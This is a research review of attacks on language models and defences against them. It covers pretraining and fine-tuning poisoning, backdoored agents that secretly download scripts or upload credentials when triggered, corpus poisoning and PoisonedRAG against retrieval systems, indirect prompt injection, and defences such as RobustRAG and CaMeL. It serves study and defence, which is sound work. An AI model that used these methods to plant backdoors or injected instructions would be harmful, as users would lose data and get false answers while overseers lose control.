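Getting 250 poisoned pages into the training data would take about 190,000 attempts. Most would fail only because the page has no comments, so an attacker who skipped such pages would need about 6,300. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, where spam protection could raise both numbers. Advertisements don't work for this purpose because their text doesn't appear in the page that the crawler saves.

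Attackers can also poison the smaller datasets used for fine-tuning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers often get this data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. It cites work by Wan and colleagues in which 100 planted examples were enough to make a model treat chosen phrases as negative. Rando and Tramèr poisoned the human ratings that developers use to train reward models.

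A trigger can be an ordinary feature of text, which a check for rare strings would miss. Qi and colleagues used a sentence structure and a writing style as triggers in 2021, and Sheng and colleagues later used punctuation marks.

An attacker can also publish a model whose weights already contain the backdoor. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) showed that a trigger can keep working after the user fine-tunes the downloaded model on clean data. Fine-tuning tends to erase backdoors in the upper layers, so *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) put them in the first layers, which fine-tuning changes less. Its triggers were combinations of strings, which are harder to find by trying one word at a time.

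### How many documents a backdoor needs

Souly and colleagues, in a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, the attack would get harder as models grew, because larger models train on more text.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient amount. The smallest model therefore saw 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

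Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, the trigger, and 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, a behavior that is harmless and easy to measure. The researchers had the model continue 300 texts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 50.

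The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but succeeded at every size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. With 500 documents, the four sizes ended with similar increases in perplexity. With 250, the charts in Anthropic's summary of the study show an increase of about 240 for the smallest model and 400 to 520 for the others, so the smallest model was the hardest to poison.

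Two further experiments gave similar results. In the first, Souly and colleagues resumed training a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. However, the model needed more of them when many arrived in the same batch (the group of examples used for one parameter update). The researchers suspect that the number of separate updates matters.

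In the second, they fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For n training examples, β of them poisoned, they fitted the formula

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−s), with s = 0.86^β.

By this formula, reaching 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 34 out of 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit as well.

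The main experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could plant a more complex behaviour, or that the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters. Anthropic calls both questions open and argues that attackers have more trouble getting any text into a training set than producing enough of it.

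### Tests with more complex behaviour

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned to plant a backdoor. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out requests by running commands. When triggered, the backdoor made an agent download and run a script controlled by the attacker. One trigger was a rare string, which an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was a company's name in a file path, which could occur in a user's own request.

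| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Ordinary file path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |

In these figures, a prompt counts as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, 92.7% would correspond to a success rate of about 8% per attempt. If some prompts were more vulnerable than others, the average rate per attempt would be higher.

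The results come from documents that state the rule in ordinary prose, for example in what looks like a programmer's note. Sample conversations showing the behaviour were much less effective, with 3.2% success for the file path in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites a copied response pattern more easily than something the model has learned as a fact.

They also tried smaller amounts of poison with the rare string and the largest model, running each test once. Success fell from 20.0% with about 500,000 poisoned documents to 1.4% with 2,500. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to make models reliably produce gibberish. Planting a command that survives later training therefore seems to take far more poison. Models of all three sizes were trained on the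 same amount of text, so the experiment doesn't test whether the number of poisoned documents required stays constant as the training data grows.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested how many poisoned examples it takes to plant a backdoor during fine-tuning. The backdoored agent behaved normally until the system date reached a chosen year, then uploaded the user's credentials while its replies mentioned only the requested work. Across 161 training runs, the backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, but it often worked with about 1,000 or more.

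This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but Pallakonda and colleagues varied the clean data only fourfold. They also used many more poisoned examples than the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues needed to make GPT-3.5 switch languages. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent often uploaded credentials without the trigger, which made the backdoor easier to notice.

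The proportion of poisoned data can still matter. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), doubling the clean data neutralized an attack when every update used the whole training set, but not when each update used a batch of 32 examples. With 20 poisoned and 200 clean examples, for instance, poison makes up 9% of every full update, and doubling the clean data cuts this to 5%. In small batches the proportion varies, so some updates still contain plenty of poison. Large models train on batches, which may be one reason extra clean text weakens these attacks so little.

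### Cleaning the training data

If a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model, a filter has to catch nearly every planted document. One that removed 90% of 2,500 would leave 250. The filters that Graf and colleagues tested screen for poor writing and the wrong language, and they passed pages with planted comments and pages with natural ones at similar rates (5.5% and 7.2%). Having a language model rewrite the text removed planted gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims in favour of a product or company. Graf and colleagues propose removing comments, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post. This would block one way of planting text, but they didn't measure how well it works.

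Developers can use outlier detection to look for planted examples by their effect on a model. They train a model on the suspect data and compare the internal vectors of examples that share a label. Examples with the trigger may form a separate group because the model relies on the trigger to label them. *RPP* (2026) reports tests of such methods on image classifiers. Activation clustering found 97.8% of the poisoned examples in a simple attack, with 2.8% false alarms, but only 9.3% in an attack called Narcissus, with 26.7% false alarms. Another method, ASSET, found 92.1% of the Narcissus examples but only 52.9% in an attack called Sleeper Agent.

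False alarms do less harm here than in a filter for incoming messages, since a developer can usually spare 3% of the training data. Missed examples are the bigger problem. These figures come from labeled images, and web text has no labels for grouping documents.

### Training the backdoor away

Further training on clean data sometimes weakens a backdoor. Souly and colleagues further trained their language-switching models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5, 100 examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%, and for Pythia, more of the same training brought it almost to zero. But this training directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose examples to counter it. Ordinary clean text weakened the Pythia backdoor only slowly.

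Later training on clean data did little to remove the backdoor from Hu and colleagues' agents. With the file-path trigger, the attack success rate against the largest model was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last. This may be because training examples without the trigger barely affect how the model responds to it.

Graf and colleagues studied a planted opinion with no trigger. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoned data raised the preference for a chosen company by 19.0 percentage points, and instruction training cut this to 2.6 points. Larger models kept less of the effect, whereas Hu and colleagues' larger models kept more of the backdoor. The difference may arise because a planted opinion affects ordinary answers, so ordinary training can correct it.

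### Inspecting a finished model

Someone who downloads a model can't examine its training data and often relies on benchmark scores, which can miss poisoning. On 18 benchmarks, Pallakonda and colleagues' poisoned eight-billion-parameter agents averaged within 0.6 points of the original model. Training loss also failed to show how well the attack had worked. Four runs with the same data ended with losses within 0.007 of each other, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

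A defender can search for the trigger. Liu and colleagues, for example, use gradients to find words that push a model towards a particular output, much as an attacker would. A phrase found this way isn't proof of a backdoor, because clean models have universal triggers too. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) studied triggers that work only when all of k strings are present. A defender with correctly labelled examples needed about as many to reconstruct the trigger as the attacker had needed to plant it. Without such examples, the defender has to query the suspect model, and the extra work grew with k.

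A defender may be able to detect a planted behaviour without knowing its trigger, because a model sometimes performs the planted action when its replies are sampled with more randomness than usual. One of Pallakonda and colleagues' agents uploaded credentials in 1.28% of such conversations without the trigger, so 300 conversations would have about a 98% chance of including at least one upload. Extra training by the attacker roughly halved the upload rate. The defender also has to recognize the action as malicious.

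Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for the trigger in the fine-tuned weights without running the model. A statistic computed from them ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the vocabulary. An attacker who knew which layers the method scans could defeat it by leaving those layers out of the fine-tuning and then filling them with harmless changes. The method then recovered none of 16 triggers, and in the eight models where those layers were filled with random noise, the backdoor still worked every time.

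If the planted behaviour is an action, a monitor can check each command before it runs, regardless of what triggered it. Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. All of those uploads used the same command, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would detect other malicious commands.

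## Retrieved documents, tools and systems of several components

Planted training data has to survive filtering and further training before it affects anyone. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up documents when it answers. This lets an attacker avoid both steps, because a newly published page can be in the model's input the same day.

Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant how to claim for a train ticket. One network, the query encoder, turns the question q into a vector E_q(q). A second network has already turned every passage p in the company's files into a vector E_p(p). The retriever scores each passage by

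sim(q, p) = E_q(q) · E_p(p)

and returns the k passages with the highest scores, often five or ten. A reranker may then change their order. The language model receives the developer's instructions, the question and the passages as one text. It either writes an answer or calls a tool, such as a program that files the claim, and the tool's output goes back into its input for the next step.

A spell-checker or detector that examines an employee's question runs before the system retrieves passages to answer it, so it does not check those passages. Strangers may have written them by editing a wiki, posting a review or emailing the employee.

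### Getting a passage retrieved

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, studied attackers who want their text to appear in the results for many different questions. They named the attack corpus poisoning. It leaves the retriever and its training data alone and only adds passages to the collection. The attacker needs a set of typical questions q₁ to qₙ and looks for the passage a that maximizes

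(1/n) Σ E_q(qᵢ) · E_p(a).

The average dot product between a passage's vector, E_p(a), and the question vectors equals the dot product of E_p(a) with the average question vector. One passage therefore works well for all the questions only if their vectors are close together, so Zhong and colleagues group questions with similar vectors and build one passage for each group. They start from a real passage and replace its tokens one at a time, using HotFlip's gradient estimate to choose the replacements.

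The table gives the share of unseen test questions for which at least one planted passage reached the top 20. The Natural Questions collection contains about 2.6 million Wikipedia passages.

| Retriever | 1 planted passage | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on search data | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
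| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

Contriever, which was trained without labelled pairs of questions and passages, is by far the easiest to attack. With 500 planted passages, the attack succeeded against every retriever in the table on at least half of the questions. A system that reads only the top five passages would be affected at lower rates than these.

Fifty passages built from Wikipedia questions also reached the top 20 for 94.1% of questions about finance. But they hardly transferred between retrievers, with success rates below 0.5% even between the two versions of Contriever, and they had no effect on BM25, an older method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. The attacker therefore needs a copy of the retriever, which is easy to get when a developer uses a public one. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*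 (2025) notes that the attack also assumes access to the full set of training questions. Later search methods are stronger. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) reports success rates against ANCE about 15 and 17 points higher than the HotFlip method's on two datasets.

### Getting the model to use it

A passage full of odd tokens may reach the top of the retriever's results without changing the language model's answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which the attacker picks a question and a false answer, for example that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. The retriever must return each planted passage for that question, and the language model must give the false answer after reading it.

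Each passage that Zou and colleagues planted has two parts. The first resembles the question, so that the assistant retrieves the passage. The second, written by a language model, states the false answer in ordinary prose, so that the assistant repeats it. They planted five passages per question among the 2.7 million in Natural Questions, and the assistant read the five passages that best matched each question. They compared this attack with others that met only one of these two conditions, retrieval and a false answer, or met both less reliably.

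| Planted text | Planted share of the five passages read | False answer given |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Corpus poisoning | 99% | 1% |
| GCG, aimed at the language model | 0% | 2% |
| Instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| False statement alone | 48% | 69% |
| PoisonedRAG, both parts | 96% | 97% |

The attacker achieved the 97% result without being able to query the retriever or the language model, and full access to the retriever gave the same result here. The retriever returned the planted passages for only 0.3% of 1,000 unrelated questions, and they changed none of the answers, so a company that monitors average accuracy would not notice the attack.

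But the test favours the attacker, because on average 4.8 of the five passages the model read were planted, leaving almost no correct text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted passages outnumber those containing the correct answer. When Zou and colleagues had the assistant read 50 passages per question on another dataset, HotpotQA, success fell from 99% to 41%. That is still high when only a tenth of the passages were planted, perhaps because many of the other 45 did not contain the answer. Success was also lower, between 52% and 72%, against an agent that planned its own searches.

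### Instructions inside the documents

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction, such as one to forward the user's files, in text that the system will process. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who ran a large public competition on these attacks, list emails, documents and code repositories among the possible hiding places.

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved text as one sequence of tokens, and it has learned to follow instructions written in ordinary language. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. A well-written database program, by contrast, sends its command and the user's data separately, so a customer's name can't turn into a command. Special markers can show a language model where a document begins and ends, but the model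 has to learn to respect them, and nothing guarantees that it always will.

Users sometimes want the model to follow instructions in a document, so deleting every instruction from the documents would not solve the problem. In one task from AgentDojo, a common test of agents, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly.

### Measured success rates

Developers publish the success rates of prompt injection attacks in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These rates are hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an earlier Anthropic model on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts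 would succeed 99% of the time, so some of the test scenarios must be much harder to attack than others.

Prompt injection success rates have since fallen. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Within 15 attempts, the rate was 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says its newer GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to injections than Sol.

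The setting and the safeguards around the model also affect robustness. The table combines figures from two VentureBeat reports on Anthropic's system cards with Anthropic's own figures for its browser extension.

| Model and setting | Attempts | Model alone | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser extension | Rate per attack | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% | – |
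| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 1 | 7.03% | 2.09% |

The browser figures count individual attacks, so they aren't directly comparable with the 57.1%. Anthropic gave the attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment, so the share of environments with at least one success could be much higher than 1.4%. The tests in the two coding rows may have used different attacks, so they don't show that the newer model is worse. VentureBeat describes the attacker in the Opus 4.8 test as adaptive.

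The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample, that result would still be consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of scenarios. The article adds that OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Prompt injection succeeds more often when the attacker can make more attempts. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used language models to write and improve the attacks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the most robust target. It resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but 66% at the largest budget.

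### Filtering and reranking

The easiest defence is to discard suspicious passages before the model reads them. Zhong and colleagues' passages look like gibberish, so a simple filter for unnatural text can catch them. Zou and colleagues' passages are fluent, and a perplexity filter strict enough to catch most of them would also discard a large share of the clean ones. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes an attack whose passages are nonsensical but which perplexity filters also have trouble detecting. In preliminary tests, training the retriever on such passages made the attack less successful without harming ordinary searches.

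Zou and colleagues also tried rewording each question before the search, so that the planted passages would match it less closely. This lowered the attack's success rate only from 97% to 87%. Removing duplicate passages had no effect, because the language model had worded each one differently.

Adding BM25 to the retriever would help against Zhong and colleagues' passages, but a passage that repeats the words of the question would probably rank well under BM25 too. Rerankers don't solve the problem either, because word-level attacks can still fool them after adversarial training.

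A filter that looks for instructions misses false facts, and it may also discard manuals, recipes and other documents that consist of instructions.

### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which has the model answer the question once from each retrieved passage and then combines the answers. This prevents a planted passage from influencing how the model reads the others.

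For multiple-choice questions, the system can take a vote among the retrieved passages. Suppose it retrieves ten passages and an attacker's passage pushes out the lowest-ranked one. If six of the nine clean passages lead to answer A and three to answer B, the planted passage can raise B's total only to four, so A still wins. In general, if the leading answer is ahead among the clean passages by more than k′, the number of planted passages, it is certain to win whatever the planted passages contain.

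Free-text answers rarely match word for word, so RobustRAG counts how many answers contain each keyword. With ten answers and the default settings, it discards keywords that appear in only one. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages. One planted passage can't get a new keyword through this filter, but it can add a second occurrence of a keyword that only one clean answer contains, which keeps that keyword in. Xiang and colleagues therefore generate a final answer for every combination of these borderline keywords and certify the question only if all the answers are correct.

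On 100 questions about recent news, a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model with ordinary retrieval answered 69% correctly. RobustRAG answered 71% correctly, with 38% of the questions certified against one planted passage in ten. On a multiple-choice version, it answered 81% correctly, with 71% certified. When Xiang and colleagues planted a prompt injection, accuracy on the free-text questions was 5% with ordinary retrieval and 72% with RobustRAG.

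The method reduces answer quality more when answers are longer. For short biographies, a language-model judge scored ordinary retrieval 78.4 out of 100, the keyword method 64.8, and a variant that combines the predictions for each next token 71.2. Answering took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long. Questions that require facts from two passages are also a problem, since no single passage contains the answer.

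The certificate holds only if the attacker controls just a few of the passages, and certified accuracy falls to zero when the attacker plants five of the ten. PoisonedRAG plants five per question, and its passages would win the vote if most of them were retrieved. Xiang and colleagues consider this unlikely in web search, where an attacker would have to get several sites into the top results. It may be easier in an internal wiki that any employee can edit.

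### Teaching the model which sources to obey

Developers first tried to strengthen the boundary between trusted and untrusted text by changing the prompt. Spotlighting marks off untrusted text with special delimiters, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested both defenses with an automated adaptive attack, which succeeded more than 95% of the time. Human attackers also found 265 successful injections against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching.

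*The Instruction Hierarchy* proposes training the model to follow the instruction from the more privileged source when two instructions conflict. A developer's instruction outranks a user's, and both outrank text from a tool. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that published methods train at most three or four levels of privilege, and attempts five.

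Ranking sources by privilege works only if the software around the model labels each text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes attacks that imitate the markers of a more privileged source inside a tool's output. A model that has learned the ranking perfectly will then give the attacker's text more weight because of its training.

Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that a model trained on hand-written attacks may fail on new ones, even in the same scenario, and describes training Gemini on a much broader set. The loss of usefulness from such training is harder to see than the loss from a filter. For example, a model that has learned to distrust tool output may refuse to follow the instructions in a file even when the user asks it to.

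### Restricting what untrusted text can cause

All of these methods except RobustRAG's vote rely on a model or filter to recognize the attack. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes a stricter rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger any consequential action.

The CaMeL design splits an assistant's work between two models. For example, a user might ask the assistant to summarize the latest email from Anna and send the summary to Bob. A privileged model reads only this request and writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that fetches the email, has it summarized and sends the result to Bob. A second, quarantined model reads the email and writes the summary, but it can't call any tools. An instruction hidden in the email can change the summary, but it can't add a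 step to the program.

The program may still need data from the email, such as a reply address. CaMeL therefore records where each piece of data came from and checks it against a policy before every tool call, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains. A policy might forbid sending a private file to an address that appeared only in an untrusted email.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policy checks on and off. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks. Some injections succeeded when the checks were off. In the task that asks the agent to follow a file's instructions, the privileged model wrote a program that did whatever the file requested, which recreated the weakness CaMeL was meant to remove.

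*AutoDojo* (2026) indicates how much restrictive defences can limit an agent's ordinary work. Without a defence, an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.2% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, and attacks succeeded 50.4% or 34.7% of the time, depending on the type of attack. Under CaMeL and DRIFT, two such defences, attacks mostly succeeded less than 3% of the time, but agents based on some models completed under 30% of the tasks.

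Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model must write its program before seeing any tool output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that developers must document the exact format of every tool's output in advance, which it describes as a modest, one-time job. Writing programs also takes time, and *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters.

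Ordinary code can enforce narrower rules with fewer resources. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, while a program that checked each reply before delivery prevented leaks in all 15,000 attacks. Such a program can protect a secret that the developer knows in advance, but it can't decide whether a payment is legitimate. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends human approval for payments, data exports and destructive operations, which takes up the user's time.

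None of these restrictions ensures that an answer is true. If Anna's email contains a false sales figure, CaMeL will send the figure to Bob as requested.

### Testing the stages together

Suppose a planted document has a 0.9 chance of passing the cleaning step. If it passes, it has a 0.5 chance of being retrieved for the user's question, and if the model reads it, a 0.4 chance of being acted on. The chance that the attack succeeds is

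0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18.

An attacker who plants ten such documents, each with an independent chance, succeeds at least once 86% of the time.

The calculation is correct for one document, but a developer usually gets the three figures by testing each stage on a collection of attack texts and averaging the results. The next table splits an invented collection into two equal halves. Each chance is measured on the documents that reached that stage.

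| | Passes cleaning | Retrieved | Acted on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain documents | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Strange-looking documents | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.008 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.319 |

The stage averages still multiply to 0.18, yet the collection as a whole succeeds 31.9% of the time, because the documents that do well at one stage also do well at the others. An attacker who can choose will send only plain documents and succeed 63% of the time. If a(x), b(x) and c(x) are the chances for document x at the three stages, the attacker looks for

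max over x of a(x) · b(x) · c(x).

Multiplying the three separate maxima gives an upper limit on this, but it may be far too pessimistic, because the text most likely to be retrieved may be useless for changing the answer. The limit holds only if the tester has found the true maximum at each stage.

PoisonedRAG shows how testing with attacks that each target only one stage can mislead. Corpus poisoning, which targets retrieval, succeeded against the assistant 1% of the time, and GCG, which targets generation, succeeded 2% of the time. A developer who ran only these two tests might have concluded that the assistant was safe. Each attack failed at the stage it was not designed for, and a passage with one part for each stage succeeded 97% of the time.

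The same applies when a developer adds a defence. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a sanitizer, which cleans tool output before the agent reads it, against a series of increasingly adaptive attacks. The sanitizer looked secure until the last attack, which used a language model to rewrite each injection over ten rounds so that it would pass the sanitizer and still affect the agent. *SecInfer* (2025) samples several responses and has a second model choose among them. One of its tests therefore gives the attacker full access to both models and optimizes the injected text to mislead both.

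Usefulness also has to be tested end to end, because ordinary documents pass through the same stages. If three filters in sequence each keep 95% of the useful passages and make their mistakes independently, only about 86% of those passages reach the model.

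## What the surveys of the field cover and leave out

In 2022 Omar and colleagues justified a new survey, *Robust Natural Language Processing*, by arguing that earlier reviews had each covered only one part of the subject. They described one as a review of data augmentation, one of search methods, one of transformers and one of attacks, but some of these descriptions are wrong.

Yoo and colleagues ran an experiment rather than a review. They compared search algorithms in the same search spaces, so they had no reason to cover embeddings or defences, which Omar and colleagues criticise them for leaving out. An experiment can also test claims that a review only repeats. For example, one attack picks its word changes with Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a method for drawing random examples from a complicated probability distribution. Omar and colleagues list its better performance than earlier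 attacks as its strength. But Yoo and colleagues had already pointed out that its developers compared it with the genetic attack without requiring the altered texts to keep their meaning. Yoo and colleagues left it out of their own comparison because they could not replicate its results.

In *A Survey of Transformers*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2021) sort transformer variants by changes to the architecture, by pretraining and by application. They set out to cover the amount of computation attention needs on long texts, overfitting on small datasets, and adaptation to particular tasks. They don't list resistance to attack among their aims, although Omar and colleagues describe the survey as centred on robustness.

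The other two descriptions at least get the topic right. Feng and colleagues' *A Survey of Data Augmentation Approaches for NLP* (2021) is about augmentation, which developers also use simply because they have too few examples. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey is mainly about attacks, and Goyal and colleagues likewise found that earlier surveys of attacks on text discussed defences only briefly. Earlier surveys did leave a gap, but at least two of the four works were not intended as surveys of robustness.

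### The pipeline taxonomy

Omar and colleagues sort the literature under six headings: techniques, embeddings, metrics, benchmark datasets, threat models and defences. Metrics and datasets are the most useful additions, because a model's apparent robustness depends on both. In one example, a version of BERT trained to answer questions from the SQuAD dataset scored 86.5 on SQuAD's test questions and 35.6 on TriviaQA, a dataset in the same format. The score measures how well the words of an answer match the correct one. Their tables also show which papers used which metrics and embeddings.

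However, most of the headings cover topics such as metrics and benchmarks rather than stages that a text passes through, such as an embedding layer. Cleaning, tokenization and poisoned training data have no sections of their own, though attackers can exploit all three.

The survey also misclassifies several methods. It lists ASCC, which trains a model to resist synonym swaps, among the attacks, even though the resulting robustness is praised in the same passage. It classifies RanMASK, a certification method, as data augmentation. It describes projected gradient descent as a greedy search through word replacements, which is a different algorithm. It gives adversarial training, the most common kind of defence, two short paragraphs and a reference to another survey.

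Some of the questions that Omar and colleagues call open already had answers in papers they cite. They say it is unknown whether the genetic attack would succeed as often against an LSTM, but Alzantot and colleagues had used it against an LSTM. They also ask whether data augmentation might protect a model better than training with interval bounds, and whether interval training lowers clean accuracy. Jia and colleagues had found in 2019 that interval training protected a model much better than data augmentation did, but lowered its clean accuracy.

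### The claim that two-thirds of systems fail

According to *Robust Natural Language Processing*, about two-thirds of real-world language systems fail after deployment because they lack robustness. It gives essay grading and a Microsoft system for Twitter as examples, and cites *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), but that paper does not contain the two-thirds figure.

Ribeiro and colleagues present CheckList, a method for testing one ability of a model at a time, such as handling negation or typing errors. A tester can write simple sentences with known answers, or make changes that should either leave the prediction the same or move it in a known direction. Each test's failure rate is the share of its cases that the model gets wrong.

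The researchers tested commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with BERT and RoBERTa. The table shows four of their tests.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neutral sentences | 0.0% | 7.6% | 4.8% | 94.6% | 81.8% |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| "The food is not poor" | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
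| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |

These rates count sentences, not systems. Microsoft's service failed between none and all of the cases, depending on the test, so no single number describes how often it fails. An average wouldn't help either, because Ribeiro and colleagues chose to publish tests with high failure rates. (BERT and RoBERTa did badly on neutral sentences because their training data had only positive and negative labels.)

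Microsoft's service had many customers and had not failed after deployment, and its team had tested it extensively. In a session of about five hours with CheckList, the team still found many bugs it hadn't known about. This supports the more modest claim that a system in regular use can have serious faults that its usual tests miss.

The letter swaps were also random, so they are weak evidence about deliberate attacks. Ribeiro and colleagues say that CheckList can't be used directly for worst-case security problems.

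Omar and colleagues follow the two-thirds claim with the story of an Amazon recruiting tool that was biased against women, but the paper they cite for it is about evaluating automatic summaries. The story is also about bias in a model that nobody had attacked.

### A taxonomy of defences

Goyal and colleagues chose a narrower subject, defences for language models, and divide them into three main groups.

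- **Adversarial training** includes data augmentation, training that uses perturbations to prevent overfitting, and methods in which people write the difficult examples. It also includes generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces examples and another learns to tell them from real ones, and virtual adversarial training, which looks for the change that most alters the model's own prediction and so needs no labels.
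- **Perturbation control** either finds and corrects altered words or limits the directions in which a perturbation can move the embeddings.
- **Certification** covers the methods that produce certificates.

A fourth group holds methods that don't fit the other three, and further sections cover metrics, datasets and software. This division is more practical for a developer than a list of techniques, because someone who can't retrain a model can go straight to the methods that correct its input. The groups overlap, since interval training both changes how the model learns and produces a robustness certificate.

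The survey is weaker on what makes an attack valid. Its formal definition asks for the smallest change that produces the attacker's label:

minimize ‖x′ − x‖ subject to max over i ≠ t of fᵢ(x′) − f_t(x′) ≤ 0,

where t is the attacker's label and fᵢ is the model's score for label i. This suits images, but nothing in the formula rules out a small edit to a text that alters the correct label. Goyal and colleagues judge the quality of adversarial texts by how natural they look and how efficiently an attacker can produce them. A text could meet both standards and still have a new correct label.

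They also describe black-box attackers as building a replica of the model and attacking that. Many do, but TextFooler and most other search-based attacks query the victim model directly.

### Surveys that go beyond attacks on classifiers

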